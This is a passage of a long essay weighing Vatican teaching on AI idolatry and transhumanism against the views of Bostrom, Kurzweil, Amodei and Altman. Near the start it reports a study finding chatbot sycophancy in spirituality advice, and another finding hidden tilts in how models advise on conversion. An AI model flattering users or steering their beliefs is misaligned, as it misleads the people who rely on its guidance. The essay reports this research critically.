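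Pew asked a different question in June 2025, surveying 5,023 adults recruited by random sampling, which is generally more reliable than online quotas. It found that 73% thought AI should play no role at all in advising people about their faith in God (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025, *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*). The same share said they would let AI help them at least a little with daily tasks. Most Americans apparently already limit AI's role about where the Vatican would like them to, though how they use AI in private may differ from what they approve of in a survey.

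Records of conversations avoid that problem. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, randomly sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and narrowed them to about 639,000, each with a different user. Software identified 37,657 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Spirituality was not among the four largest topics, which together made up 76% of these requests.

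Anthropic's automatic grader found sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise, in 38% of the guidance conversations about spirituality, compared with 9% of guidance conversations overall. The company focused its new training on relationship advice, which had more sycophantic conversations in total, and reports that its next models were less sycophantic in every area. The grader may misjudge some conversations, and Claude's users don't represent humanity as a whole. Still, the finding about spirituality is the best evidence for the claim in Antiqua et Nova that people who worship AI are worshipping themselves, because a believer who asks for guidance and gets her own opinion back with praise is in effect consulting herself.

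Smaller studies suggest some reasons people do this. Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, read discussions on Reddit and found people using chatbots to think about faith and the meaning of life, partly because a chatbot is always available, doesn't judge and can't be burdened. They list the replacement of spiritual authorities as a risk and don't claim that their findings apply to users in general. In *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer* (2026), one participant expected to pray more honestly with an AI assistant because she could tell it things she couldn't easily tell other people. Another feared that prayer would turn into talk with "a conversation partner that is not God".

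People who let a chatbot decide for them also can't see its biases. In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) told 20 models that a user had belonged to one religion all their life and now felt drawn to another. They tried every ordered pair of 14 groups, including atheists and agnostics. Another model, whose scoring they had checked against six human raters, scored the 3,640 answers from strongly discouraging to strongly encouraging. Every model favoured some groups over others. On average, the models favoured joining Catholicism over leaving it, and treated atheism, agnosticism and the Jehovah's Witnesses less favourably.

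None of the models' replies openly urged anyone to convert, and Israelsen and colleagues decline to call the pattern bias, since some religions are harder to join than others. But a user who saw only one answer could not detect the tilt. One reply from Grok 4.20, the most uneven of the models, suggested to a simulated user that a persistent attraction to a new faith might be "what Christians call grace", with God acting first. A priest might say the same, but he would normally know the person and could be held to account for the advice. The Vatican has little reason to complain about how the models treat Catholicism, but on its own principles it should still object, because the convert would be relying on a machine to recognise the voice of God.

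### From the golden calf to the "idolatry of profit"

Francis used the image of the golden calf before anyone in the Vatican applied it to AI. In paragraph 55 of his November 2013 exhortation *Evangelii Gaudium*, he wrote that the ancient worship of the calf had returned "in a new and ruthless guise" as the idolatry of money. He was writing about the financial crisis, which he traced to people's denial that human beings come first. The idol in that paragraph is part of an economic system, and people serve it whether or not they feel devotion.

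Pope Leo XIV (2026) returned to a similar concern in January 2026 in *Preserving Human Voices and Faces*, his message for the Church's World Day of Social Communications. He criticises "naive and unquestioning reliance" on AI as an omniscient "friend" and an "oracle" of all advice. He doesn't call this reliance idolatry, although omniscience belongs to God and oracles to pagan temples. He warns instead that people lose the ability to think analytically and creatively, and he compares giving up the effort to think to burying the talents God has given them.

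Leo also warns that people who replace relationships with AI systems surround themselves with "a world of mirrors" where everything is made "in our image and likeness". The phrase echoes Genesis, in which God makes human beings in his own image. Leo's mirrors resemble the "pale reflection" in *Antiqua et Nova*, but that document says that people end up worshipping themselves, while Leo says that they are robbed of the chance to meet anyone different. He then discusses the power of the "handful of companies" behind the technology to influence behaviour, and asks lawmakers to protect people from forming emotional attachments to chatbots. His message seems to treat lonely people who confide in chatbots more as exploited customers than as idolaters.

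In paragraphs 7 to 10 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo again writes of idolatry, but he means the "idolatry of profit", and his image is the Tower of Babel. In Genesis, people who share one language set out to make a name for themselves by building a city and a tower that reaches the heavens, and God stops the work by confusing their speech. Nobody in the story worships an idol. The builders' fault is ambition, so Babel suits the people who build AI, while the golden calf suits those who worship it. In paragraph 137, Leo refuses to demonise or idolise tools.

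The main target seems to have moved from the machine back towards profit and the people who hold power over the machine. Francis had started with money, and the machine was the chief idol only in the 2025 note. Leo hasn't withdrawn the departments' charge, and a warning against idolising tools would be pointless if nobody could do it. But the profit motive better explains why so many people confide in chatbots, since companies design them to be pleasant and always available and earn money when people come back. The potter in the Book of Wisdom may therefore be a closer parallel than the worshippers at Sinai.

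### Whether "idolatry" is only a metaphor

An AI enthusiast could reply that "worship" is a figure of speech here, as it is when people say that a football fan worships his team. She expects AI to do many useful things, and she may be right or wrong about that, but she doesn't pray to it or believe that it made the world. Calling her an idolater makes her forecast sound ridiculous without showing any error in it.

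In Christian theology, idolatry is misplaced trust, and statues and incense are only its most visible form. People can therefore worship something without singing hymns to it. Jesus said that no one can serve both God and money, and the letter to the Colossians calls greed idolatry. Psalm 115 condemns those who trust in idols along with those who make them. Martin Luther, though he opposed the papacy, also taught in 1529 that whatever your heart clings to and relies on is really your god.

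I find this reply convincing as an account of what Catholics mean by the word, but it has a cost.

Trust in a made thing becomes idolatry when people rely on it for what only God can give, such as forgiveness or the final purpose of a life. The amount of trust can't be what makes it idolatry, because airline passengers trust a plane with their lives. This distinction makes sense to a believer, but someone who thinks there is no God is left only with the question of whether AI deserves the reliance people place in it. The findings about flattery and hidden leanings help answer that question more than the word "idolatry" does.

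Even for a believer, the charge of idolatry depends on facts about the person that an outsider may not know. A researcher who expects AGI to cure cancer, and would change her mind if progress stalled, is making a forecast. The word "idolatry" starts to fit if no evidence could change her mind, or if she would excuse any harm done in pursuit of AGI.

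## Why the Vatican treats transhumanism as a false promise of salvation

Vatican writers think a transhumanist who hopes to live for centuries wants something close to what Christians call salvation, and that technology can't supply it. This objection is separate from the charge of idolatry in *Antiqua et Nova*, which applies to him only if he trusts technology for what God alone can give. He may hope for such a long life without praying to anything or looking to AI for the meaning of life.

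### Definitions and the "archipelago"

*Antiqua et Nova* defines transhumanism and posthumanism by what their followers predict. Transhumanists expect technology to remove biological limits, and posthumanists expect it to change human identity so much that humanity may no longer count as truly human. The definition of posthumanists therefore includes people who dread that change, such as a bishop who fears that gene editing will end humanity as we know it.

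The International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* defines the movements more carefully, by what their members want as well as what they expect, and cites a 2005 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom for transhumanism. On this account, transhumanists keep the human individual at the centre and want him to have more of everything. A transhumanist who wants to be three hundred years old with a perfect memory still wants to be himself. Posthumanists see no fixed human form worth preserving and reject the idea that humans are at the centre of things, so they would question why remaining oneself matters.

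The commission thinks that transhumanists expect too much of human power and that posthumanists undervalue human beings. It admits that the definitions of both terms are still unsettled, and that some transhumanists also endorse a "posthuman ideal".

In paragraphs 115 and 116 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo compares these currents of thought to an "archipelago". The image fits because islands in one group can lie far apart. A biologist who wants to slow ageing in mice, an engineer who hopes to copy his mind onto a computer, and a literary scholar who writes about cyborgs may have very little in common, so a criticism that is fair to one can easily be unfair to the others.

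None of these texts condemns the wish to go beyond present limits. The commission says this wish belongs to human nature, since people are the only creatures on earth who know they are finite. Drawing on the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard, it describes four responses to that knowledge: people can treat the finite as all there is, flee into a fictitious infinity, try to come to terms with their limits, or live with the tension in the hope that fulfilment will come as a gift. The commission recommends the last response and suspects transhumanists of choosing the second.

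### Francis Bacon's "kingdom of man"

Much of this argument is older than the Vatican's interest in AI. In *Spe Salvi*, his encyclical on hope, Benedict XVI (2007) traces the modern faith in progress to Francis Bacon. Bacon thought that experiment, combined with a proper method, would give people mastery over nature. He saw this mastery as recovering the dominion over creation that humanity had lost through original sin.

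Benedict calls it disturbing that Christians, who had expected Christ to restore what humanity lost when it left Paradise, were now to expect this from science. Bacon didn't deny the faith, but in Benedict's view he moved it into private and other-worldly matters, where it no longer made any difference to the world. Bacon also predicted a "kingdom of man" full of inventions, including the aeroplane and the submarine. He was right about both, and Benedict observes that such visible successes kept confirming people's faith in progress as a whole.

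Benedict answers by distinguishing knowledge from goodness. Material knowledge accumulates, so a physics student today starts with everything Newton found out. People don't inherit honesty in the same way, because each generation is free to draw on the moral experience of earlier ones or reject it. Anyone who promises a better world guaranteed to last for ever is therefore making a false promise. Benedict thinks Karl Marx made this mistake when he assumed that fixing the economy would fix everything else, and forgot that freedom is always also "freedom for evil".

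The argument also applies to the hope that a superintelligence will bring about a golden age. If it abolished ageing and scarcity, people could still betray and bully one another, over lives lasting centuries. If it prevented this by managing everyone's choices, Benedict's objection, which can persuade nonbelievers too, would be that a structure able to guarantee goodness irrevocably would abolish freedom, and so wouldn't be good.

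Benedict's argument that guaranteed goodness is incompatible with freedom needs some qualification, since Catholics believe that the saints in heaven are free although they can no longer sin. He probably means a guarantee that someone imposes from outside, since he goes on to say that nobody can redeem human beings "simply from outside". The argument also doesn't apply to modest hopes, such as a researcher's promise that fewer people will die of heart disease, because they don't guarantee that people will behave well.

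Benedict blames Christians as well as Bacon. He writes that modern Christianity, faced with the successes of science, largely restricted its attention to the individual and his salvation, and so lost sight of how great its task was. If he is right, the people who now hope to transform the whole human condition have taken up a task the churches had neglected.

### The body is not a container

The Vatican's most philosophical objection concerns what a person is. *Antiqua et Nova* says that spirit and matter form a single nature (paragraphs 16 and 17). It denies that the soul is a part kept inside the body, or that the body is a shell around the real self. The theologians' commission uses a term that goes back to Aristotle and the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas. It calls the soul the "form" of the body, meaning that the soul organises matter into one living human being.

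The commission mentions people who think of self-awareness as a set of data that could be transferred to something more durable than flesh. On the Catholic account, there is no such separable self to transfer, so copying a dead man's memories onto a computer wouldn't move him there, even though the copy might talk exactly like him. The commission compares this way of thinking to Gnosticism, a family of ancient religious movements whose followers generally hoped to escape from matter through secret knowledge. It takes the comparison from Francis, who warned of a new Gnosticism that promises to free people from the body and from all dependence.

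The commission also says that people who pursue a perfect body through cosmetic surgery or performance drugs exalt an ideal body and don't love their own, which gets tired and grows old, even if they seem to love their bodies too much. They come to think of the body as something they own, like a car, when they ought to think of themselves as being a body.

The commission thinks transhumanists forget that dependence and vulnerability are integral to human experience, because every human life begins with a child who did nothing to bring itself into existence and needed others to feed and hold it. The commission takes a similar view of disability, though with some hesitation, and says the subject needs much more thought. It writes that God does not directly will congenital disabilities, but that a disability can become an inescapable part of who a disabled person is, and also an occasion for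 wisdom and good.

Disabled people disagree about whether disabilities should be cured. Many Deaf people regard deafness as a culture with its own languages, and some have opposed cochlear implants for children. But many people with spinal injuries would gladly take a cure.

The claim that the body belongs to the person is much stronger than the claim that its limits do. Someone can fully accept the first and still want the body to no longer get cancer. Most research on ageing aims to keep bodies working, which is hard to reconcile with contempt for the body.

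Catholic doctrine itself raises a bigger difficulty. Christians believe that the body will be resurrected and that the risen body will not die. The commission says that it will still be a man's or a woman's body. A human being who can't die is therefore still human, so mortality can't be strictly essential to being human. This makes it hard to take literally Francis's remark, in his 2023 peace message, that people are mortal "by definition". Catholics can consistently say that everyone in this life is in fact mortal, that people harm themselves by despising limits they can't remove, and that only God can give lasting freedom from death.

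### Human beings as drafts

In paragraph 117 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo objects that if we treat humanity as something to surpass, we make weaker lives expendable. If we see people today as an early version of something better, we are tempted to value each of them by how close they come to it. A man with advanced dementia or a woman who can't afford upgrades would then be valued less.

The commission fears a social division between an enhanced humanity, perhaps even an immortal one, and a "primitive" humanity on its way to extinction, and it asks who would decide which group each person belonged to. It also notes that hospitals and schools exist because people share certain needs. This point about shared needs seems the best version of the argument, since it holds even if nobody despises the weak. Rich people pay taxes for public hospitals partly because they may need one themselves. If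 they could buy bodies that never fell ill, the hospitals would lose some of their most influential supporters.

The worry has some historical basis. Julian Huxley, the English biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Transhumanists today generally reject coercive eugenics, and Huxley's opinions don't bind them. Still, his example shows that a person can sincerely want to improve humanity while ranking the people who already exist.

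The argument has a logical gap. Health workers who vaccinate children against polio don't imply that polio survivors are worth less. Getting from "this condition is bad" to "this person is expendable" requires the assumption that people's worth depends on what they can do, and a transhumanist can deny that. Catholics deny it because they believe God gives every person the same dignity. A transhumanist needs some other ground for equality, but can certainly have one. Leo's warning works better as a prediction about what a society might gradually come to believe, but neither he nor the commission offers the evidence such a prediction needs.

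The commission also raises a practical objection in paragraph 63, suggesting that transhumanism acts as a "mass distraction" from humanity's most urgent problems. It would rather people who want to improve humanity made sure that every family can afford to bring up children. It gives no figures for how much money or effort transhumanists have diverted. Some of the research transhumanists favour, such as work on dementia, would also help many ordinary people, including poor people if they could get the treatment.

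### Why nobody can manufacture fulfilment

Leo makes the most specifically Christian argument in paragraphs 126 to 128 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, drawing on Aquinas. He says that the fulfilment people long for comes through grace, which no one can produce by technical means. In Catholic teaching, grace is God's free gift, and it lifts people beyond what their nature can achieve.

Aquinas worked out the underlying reasoning in his *Summa Theologiae*. He argued that wealth, fame, power, pleasure, bodily health and the other things people suppose will make them happy could not satisfy a will that is able to want goodness without limit. Only God could do that, and no creature can reach God by its own natural powers. He then considered the objection that nature has failed people if it gave them a desire they can't fulfil. Aquinas answered that nature gave humans no fur or claws either, but gave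 them reason and hands with which to get clothes and weapons. In the same way, it gave them free will, with which they can turn to God, who can make them happy. He added, quoting Aristotle, that what our friends do for us we in a sense do ourselves.

A drug might one day give a lonely person exactly the feeling of having a friend, but he still wouldn't have one. If human fulfilment consists in friendship with God, a device can't produce it, however clever the engineers are, because friendship isn't something anyone can manufacture.

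In this view, a longer life would not bring salvation by itself. Ambrose, the fourth-century bishop of Milan, said at his brother's funeral that God had given death as a remedy, and that without grace immortality would be more of a burden than a blessing. Benedict describes eternal life as a plunge into "the vastness of being", in which joy overwhelms us. He contrasts this with time as we know it, which has a before and an after. A treatment for ageing would only give us more of that ordinary time.

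Leo's argument doesn't depend on transhumanist technology failing, so he could keep it unchanged even if scientists cured ageing. For the same reason, it is no reason to expect them to fail. To an atheist, the argument amounts only to the claim that people have a longing nothing will satisfy. He may reply that he would still gladly live three hundred years with that longing partly satisfied.

### Divinisation and its imitation

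Christians have their own doctrine of going beyond the human, called divinisation, or *theosis* in Greek. Athanasius wrote in the fourth century that the Son of God became human to make us God, and the commission collects similar sayings from Irenaeus in the second century to Aquinas in the thirteenth. Theologians mean that God lets people share in his own life while they remain creatures, not that people become additional gods. A traditional comparison is with iron in a fire, which glows and burns like the fire but is still iron.

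At the start of his *Paradiso*, Dante coined the word *trasumanar*, meaning to pass beyond the human. Henry Francis Cary's 1814 English translation renders it as "transhuman". The commission quotes Dante's line and claims the idea for Christianity, which had it several centuries before Huxley.

In both divinisation and transhumanism, people hope to escape death, to understand far more than they do now, and to become something they can hardly imagine. This likeness leads the Vatican to see transhumanism as an imitation. The commission refers to the serpent in Genesis, who tells Eve that she and Adam will be like gods if they eat the fruit. Early Christian writers such as Irenaeus thought that God had always meant to raise human beings to a likeness of himself, and that Adam and Eve went wrong by trying to take it for themselves.

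The commission therefore objects mainly to the means. It sees transhumanism as people's attempt to raise themselves to a higher state, whereas divinisation is a gift from God. Benedict, following the French theologian Henri de Lubac, also insists that Christians have always understood salvation as social, the reunion of a humanity that sin had scattered. A rich man who has himself frozen in the hope that doctors will one day revive him is seeking a more solitary kind of salvation.

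In paragraph 24, the commission contrasts divinisation with the dream of becoming like gods found in "certain forms" of transhumanism or posthumanism. In paragraph 161, it calls divinisation the exact opposite of "transhumanist self-deification", without that qualification. The earlier wording is fairer, because someone who wants to avoid Alzheimer's disease and see her great-grandchildren grow up isn't trying to deify herself.

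In paragraph 147, the commission says that the desire that can be glimpsed in transhumanist dreams is fulfilled in Christ, and that grace fulfils even those human desires that exceed human strength. On this view, transhumanists settle for too little, because they seek more of this life when God offers them a share in his own.

### One implant, two patients

The Vatican supports medical care and doesn't ask anyone to endure illness for the good of their soul. The commission welcomes early diagnosis, prevention campaigns and better knowledge of drugs. *Antiqua et Nova* affirms the Church's support for genuine scientific progress. Leo accepts medicine, the relief of suffering, and technology that fits within a human-centred vision. It is harder to determine where this acceptance ends.

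In January 2024, Noland Arbaugh, an American who had lost the use of his limbs in a diving accident, became the first person to receive a brain implant from Neuralink, one of Elon Musk's companies. He learned to move a cursor and play online chess by thinking. Nothing in the Vatican texts counts against this use of the implant, which restores some of the abilities he lost and makes it easier for him to deal with other people. Musk has spoken of eventually merging people with AI, which is the sort of ambition the Vatican criticises, but Arbaugh can use the device without sharing that ambition.

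Suppose a healthy lawyer wants a similar implant so she can search case law by thought. Her implant would count as enhancement, which the commission defines as using technology to improve people's abilities "beyond what is considered normal or average". The commission asks how far people may improve performance while keeping the good of the human being as the ultimate goal. It leaves that question open and doesn't say that enhancement is wrong.

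The Vatican's criticisms of transhumanism raise the questions of whether a lawyer who wants an implant has a purpose for it or can't bear to be ordinary, and whether her colleagues could refuse one and keep their jobs. Catholic medical ethics has also traditionally required a proportionate reason for cutting into a healthy body, so the surgery itself would need to be justified. A Catholic could probably accept an implant that was safe and reversible and that others could freely decline. If her firm made it a condition of employment, the Catholic objection would be strong and much the same as a trade union's.

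The line between treatment and enhancement is too blurred to settle such cases on its own. Vaccines give people immunity they would not normally have, and the Vatican does not object to them. If most lawyers got implants that improved their abilities, the average ability would rise, and a lawyer who had fallen below it could call her own implant a treatment. A later implant might let Noland Arbaugh, who is paralyzed, use a computer faster than any able-bodied person, and it would be cruel to slow it down just so that it still counted as treatment.

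The commission even lists artificial fertilisation as a form of enhancement, although infertile couples use it to get what other couples have without help. The Church rejects in vitro fertilisation mainly because it separates conception from sexual union and often destroys embryos, so calling it an enhancement doesn't explain the objection. The Church has been more definite about altering genes. In its 2008 instruction *Dignitas Personae*, the doctrine department accepted in principle gene therapy on a patient's own body cells, but rejected genetic engineering meant to improve the human gene pool. It feared that people would start to treat qualities admired in a particular culture as if they made someone more human.

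### Whether love needs suffering

In paragraph 120 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo claims that ending all suffering would also end love. If this is true, transhumanists who want to abolish suffering are unknowingly pursuing something terrible.

The claim that love requires suffering can't be true without qualification, because Christians believe that the saints in heaven still love but no longer suffer. In the Book of Revelation, God wipes away every tear, and there is no more mourning or pain. Benedict says that joy will overwhelm the people in heaven. Traditional Catholic teaching also holds that the divine nature can't suffer at all, and Christians don't believe that God began to love only when he became able to suffer.

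There is also some earthly evidence. In 2019 researchers described Jo Cameron, a retired Scottish teacher whose rare genetic mutations leave her feeling almost no pain and very little anxiety. She is married and has children, and she doesn't seem to love less for feeling so little pain. But she is only one person, and a life with little pain can still include suffering.

It is much more plausible to claim only that, in this life, loving someone exposes us to grief. A pill that made a mother unable to grieve for her son would probably work by making him matter less to her. So anyone determined never to suffer would have to avoid attachments or weaken them. This is a good argument against abolishing the *capacity* to suffer, but not against curing the illness that would have killed the son, which prevents the grief by preventing his death. Most transhumanists who write about ageing want cures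 of this kind. Leo's warning better fits the few, such as the British philosopher David Pearce, who hope to redesign the brain so that nobody suffers at all.

Suffering also gives people occasions for love, such as sitting up with a sick friend, but it would be perverse to keep the friend ill for that reason. People can show love without suffering, as parents do when they care for healthy children.

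### Christians who take another view

Some Christians call themselves transhumanists. The Christian Transhumanist Association, a mostly American group dating from the 2010s, declares that God's mission includes renewing creation and humanity, and that Christ calls people to take part by working against illness, hunger, injustice and death. Its members regard science as an expression of the image of God in human beings. They would agree with the Vatican that salvation comes from God, but they see no reason why God shouldn't work through scientific research.

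The idea is older than the association. Nikolai Fedorov, a devout Russian Orthodox librarian who died in 1903, taught that humanity's common task was to use science to bring every dead person back to life. One of the commission's main charges against transhumanism is that it is individualistic, but that is hard to say of Fedorov's plan, however mad it sounds. The commission also complains that believers in progress forget the victims of history, but Fedorov wanted to resurrect them.

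Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and paleontologist, is a more awkward case for Catholics. He expected evolution to carry humanity towards a final unity in Christ, and thought technology would help by knitting human minds together. Huxley was his friend and admirer. The Vatican warned Catholics in 1962 that Teilhard's books contained serious errors, but in 2015 Francis cited him with approval in a footnote to *Laudato si'*.

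Academic theologians have mostly looked for a middle position. *Is a Christian Transhumanism Possible?*, published in a journal of the Jesuit university in Madrid, treats the question as one of conditions and limits. It cites a 2022 paper in which Jason Eberl, an American Catholic bioethicist, asks whether a Christian can be a transhumanist. In 2014, Eberl had drawn on Aquinas's account of human nature to argue that some physical and cognitive enhancements could help people flourish, but that drugs to improve people's emotions or morals were more likely to do harm. Ronald Cole-Turner, a Protestant theologian who co-edited a book on transhumanism and the church, has pointed out that Christians talked about going beyond the human long before the secular movement existed, and thinks they should be slow to give up the idea. These writers were working before Leo's encyclical, but their work suggests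 that his description of transhumanism covers too many people.

The Vatican departments' charge that posthumanists treat the body as an obstacle has a similar fault. The commission's leading example of a posthumanist is the philosopher Rosi Braidotti, who insists that all thinking is embodied. Like the Vatican, N. Katherine Hayles rejects the fantasy that a mind could do without a body, and she wrote *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), one of the best-known books in the field, largely to attack it.

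The commission also attributes to both movements the slogan that "everything that technology can do must be done" to improve the human condition. Few transhumanists would accept that slogan without qualification. Bostrom, whom the commission cites as an authority on the movement, is at least as well known for warning that some technologies could wipe out humanity.

Christian transhumanists and the Vatican still disagree about whether God could give his gift through technology. Catholics can't rule this out merely because technology is material. Aquinas taught that physical things can convey grace when God uses them as instruments, as he does with the water in baptism. But Catholics baptise with water because they believe Christ told them to, and they have no such instruction from him to seek grace through a drug for ageing.

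## How transhumanists and AGI developers answer

Most transhumanists think that ageing kills people, that this is bad, and that anybody who could stop it should try. They don't ask whether God might work through a drug for ageing. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom set out much of the case against ageing two decades before *Magnifica Humanitas*. The heads of two leading AI companies now make some of the same promises, often with dates.

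### The dragon

In *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant*, Bostrom (2002) imagines a planet ruled by a dragon that eats ten thousand people every evening, and later a hundred thousand. No weapon can hurt it, so people adapt. The king builds a railway to deliver the victims, who are always old. Spiritual men promise an afterlife without dragons, and orators explain that being eaten is part of being human. When engineers design a missile that could kill the dragon, the king's adviser on morality objects that finitude is a blessing and that killing the dragon would undermine human dignity. A small boy says he wants his granny back. The missile takes twelve years to build and kills the dragon, but the king asks why they started so late.

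In Nick Bostrom's "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant", the dragon stands for ageing. Bostrom argues that the people in the story have compelling reasons to kill it, and that because our situation is closely analogous, we have compelling reasons to get rid of ageing. He wants more healthy years, and sees no point in adding years of sickness at the end of life. He doesn't blame earlier generations for making peace with death, since they could do nothing else. But once research might slow ageing, he thinks stories that encourage acceptance become "fatal barriers to urgently needed action". He estimates that ageing kills about 70 people a minute, so if a cure came a year late, the additional deaths would exceed Canada's population at the time he wrote.

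Bostrom took the adviser's phrases, mostly word for word, from Leon Kass, an American bioethicist. These phrases fit Catholic teaching less well. Saint Paul calls death the last enemy, and the Vatican's writers welcome medical research. The Church has opposed some research that might help the old, notably on embryonic stem cells, but its objection is that the research destroys embryos, not that people ought to die on time. The closest Catholic parallel to the adviser is Ambrose, who said that God gave death as a remedy.

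The fable's ending also counts against reading it as a plea for haste. A week before the planned launch, the chief scientist tells the king that the missile is ready. Firing it that night would save seven hundred thousand people, but a miss would set the project back about four years, so the king tells her to check everything again.

### Dignity and the people who stay as they are

Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) disputes Kass's call to respect "the special gift that is our own given nature". Bostrom writes that Mother Nature, had she been a real parent, "would have been in jail for child abuse and murder". He argues that nature's gifts are sometimes poisoned, and mentions cancer, dementia and our susceptibility to murder and racism.

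Bostrom discusses two fears, that becoming posthuman might degrade a person and that posthumans might threaten everyone else. (By "posthuman" he means a being with far greater health and abilities than any human now has, which is closer to what the Vatican calls transhumanism.) He mentions a third objection, that posthumans might offend "some supernatural being", but sets it aside. He therefore doesn't address the Vatican's most important argument, about what people can receive only from God.

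Bostrom has a reply to Leo XIV's warning that the pursuit of a better humanity makes weaker lives expendable. He argues that societies already include people of very different abilities, and that laws stop the strong from enslaving the weak. The tallest nine-tenths of the population could in principle band together against the shortest tenth, but they don't. He also expects a continuum of people with different enhancements, not two separate species. Western societies have extended full moral status to women, non-white people and men without property, and he sees no reason why including posthumans should exclude anyone else.

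According to *Transhumanists and “Human Dignity”*, a response in the conservative religious magazine First Things, Bostrom's position is that we needn't fear a posthuman future if we all agree that every form of posthumanity has equal dignity. His argument depends heavily on that agreement, and although he shows that enhanced and unenhanced people could live as equals, he can't show that they would choose to.

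A bigger problem for Bostrom is a parenthesis in which he calls fetuses, late-stage Alzheimer's patients and the brain dead "problematic borderline cases" and suggests that their moral status should perhaps be decided separately. Some of these are the people Catholics are most anxious to protect. He also says that dignity consists in what we are and could become, not in our "causal origin". A woman with advanced Alzheimer's can't become much in this life, and Catholics base her dignity on her origin, as someone God made and loves. Bostrom could still base her dignity on what she is, but he would need to explain what that means once her memory and reason have gone.

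### Life in a solved world

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what would happen if people built a superintelligence safely and used it wisely, so that nobody needed human effort for any practical purpose and human nature became malleable. As Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* explains, most earlier utopias still had problems and only handled them better. Bostrom's has almost nothing left to fix, and he describes the remaining challenge as "not technological but philosophical and spiritual".

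The philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024) explains the difficulty in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*. Bostrom calls the loss of paid work "shallow redundancy", and he thinks a culture of leisure could deal with it, with more art, sport, conversation and even spirituality. "Deep redundancy" is worse, because machines would also be better at the things people do to improve themselves. Tiny robots could exercise a man's muscles while he slept, and an AI could edit Greek into his brain, so he would have no practical reason to go running or study Greek.

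Bostrom answers that such lives could be full of pleasure and beauty, and that an AI could design absorbing challenges for people, which he calls "artificial purpose". He also develops a theory on which someone can live meaningfully by loving and appreciating what is good, without producing anything. Hammerton finds the theory plausible, but complains that Bostrom doesn't systematically defend it against its rivals or explain how much pleasure would make up for a loss of meaning.

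Bostrom's theory partly resembles Catholic tradition. Aquinas thought that perfect happiness consists in seeing God, which has no practical use. But Aquinas's God also loves the saints who contemplate him, and Bostrom's utopians would have to find something else worth that much attention. Pope Leo says that no technique can produce fulfilment. Bostrom is far more hopeful about life in his utopia, but he agrees that solving every technical problem would leave open the question of what life is for.

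### Kurzweil's date for the merger

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, sounds much more religious. He helped to popularise "the singularity", roughly the point at which AI improves so fast that nobody can foresee what follows. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he predicted that AI would reach human-level intelligence around 2029 and that humans and computers would essentially merge around 2045, Fortune (2026) reports. He titled an earlier book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. When asked in a documentary whether God exists, he answered, "Not yet." He has kept his dead father's papers in the hope that an AI can recreate him.

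Kurzweil is a near-ideal example of the technical salvation narrative that the Vatican criticizes. Still, his prediction of human-level AI by 2029 is an ordinary forecast, and it looks much less eccentric now than it did in 2005. His predicted merger of humans with machines is harder to assess. Engineers could show that they had connected brains to computers, but no measurement would settle whether a mind that ran mostly on machinery was still Kurzweil, or whether he was better off. The Catholic view that a person is a body as well as a mind implies that he might have died.

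### What Amodei and Altman promise

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, objects in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) to some AI leaders talking as if they were prophets leading their people to salvation. He thinks it is "dangerous to view practical technological goals in essentially religious terms", a view close to Leo's. He also avoids the term AGI and writes about "powerful AI" instead, by which he means millions of copies of a system smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields.

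He also doubts that such a system would transform the world in days, because cells grow at their own speed, some data doesn't exist yet, and clinical trials take time. He writes that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". He still expects large gains in medicine, mainly because he thinks that a few discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drive most progress in biology, and that a larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries ten times as fast.

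Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is less cautious. Altman (2025) opens *The Gentle Singularity* by announcing that "the takeoff has started" and says his industry is building "a brain for the world". But he also expects that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes.

The table separates forecasts that somebody could check from claims about what finally matters.

| Writer | Promise | What kind of claim |
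|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI | Testable forecast |
| Amodei | Cancer cases and deaths down by 95% or more; most mental illness cured | Testable forecast |
| Amodei | Human lifespan doubled to about 150 | Testable, though confirmation could take decades |
| Amodei | More of people's lives spent in moments of love, beauty and transcendence | Researchers could count the experiences, but not show what they are worth |
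| Amodei | A future of "transcendent beauty" that we can help to make real | Ultimate meaning |
| Altman | Systems that find novel insights in 2026; robots that do real-world tasks in 2027 | Testable forecasts; the first has come true, most clearly in mathematics |
| Altman | Abundant intelligence and energy in the 2030s | Testable forecast |
| Altman | With these and good governance, "we can theoretically have anything else" | Ultimate meaning, if he intends it literally |
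| Altman | A slow "merge", with some people choosing to "plug in" | Testable as an event; whether it would be good for them is a question of meaning |

Most of Amodei's promises are forecasts, and he repeatedly says he may be wrong. He sees no strong reason to think AI will favour peace or democracy, since it can help bad people as well as good ones. Benedict XVI made much the same point when he said that goodness doesn't accumulate the way knowledge does. Amodei says meaning comes mostly from human relationships, and that people will go on enjoying things AI could do better.

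His religious language is mostly in the essay's title and ending. The title is from a 1967 poem by Richard Brautigan, in which machines watch over people who have returned to nature. At the end he writes that many people would be moved to tears to see these ideals come true. That isn't much evidence of idolatry, since people could reasonably have wept when smallpox ended without worshipping the vaccine.

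Altman's claim that, with intelligence and energy, people could theoretically have anything else is more open to the Vatican's criticism. He calls these two things the fundamental limits on human progress, which is close to the overvaluing of intelligence that Leo describes. He also puts "and good governance" in brackets, although Benedict thought no invention could guarantee that people would govern well. His last sentence, "May we scale smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence", sounds like a blessing.

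Fortune reported in July 2026 that Altman said he was thinking, for the first time in more than a decade, about "what is the next thing" after superintelligent AI. A Catholic might see Augustine's restless heart in this, but it may just be how company founders think.

### Cures, limits and eternal life

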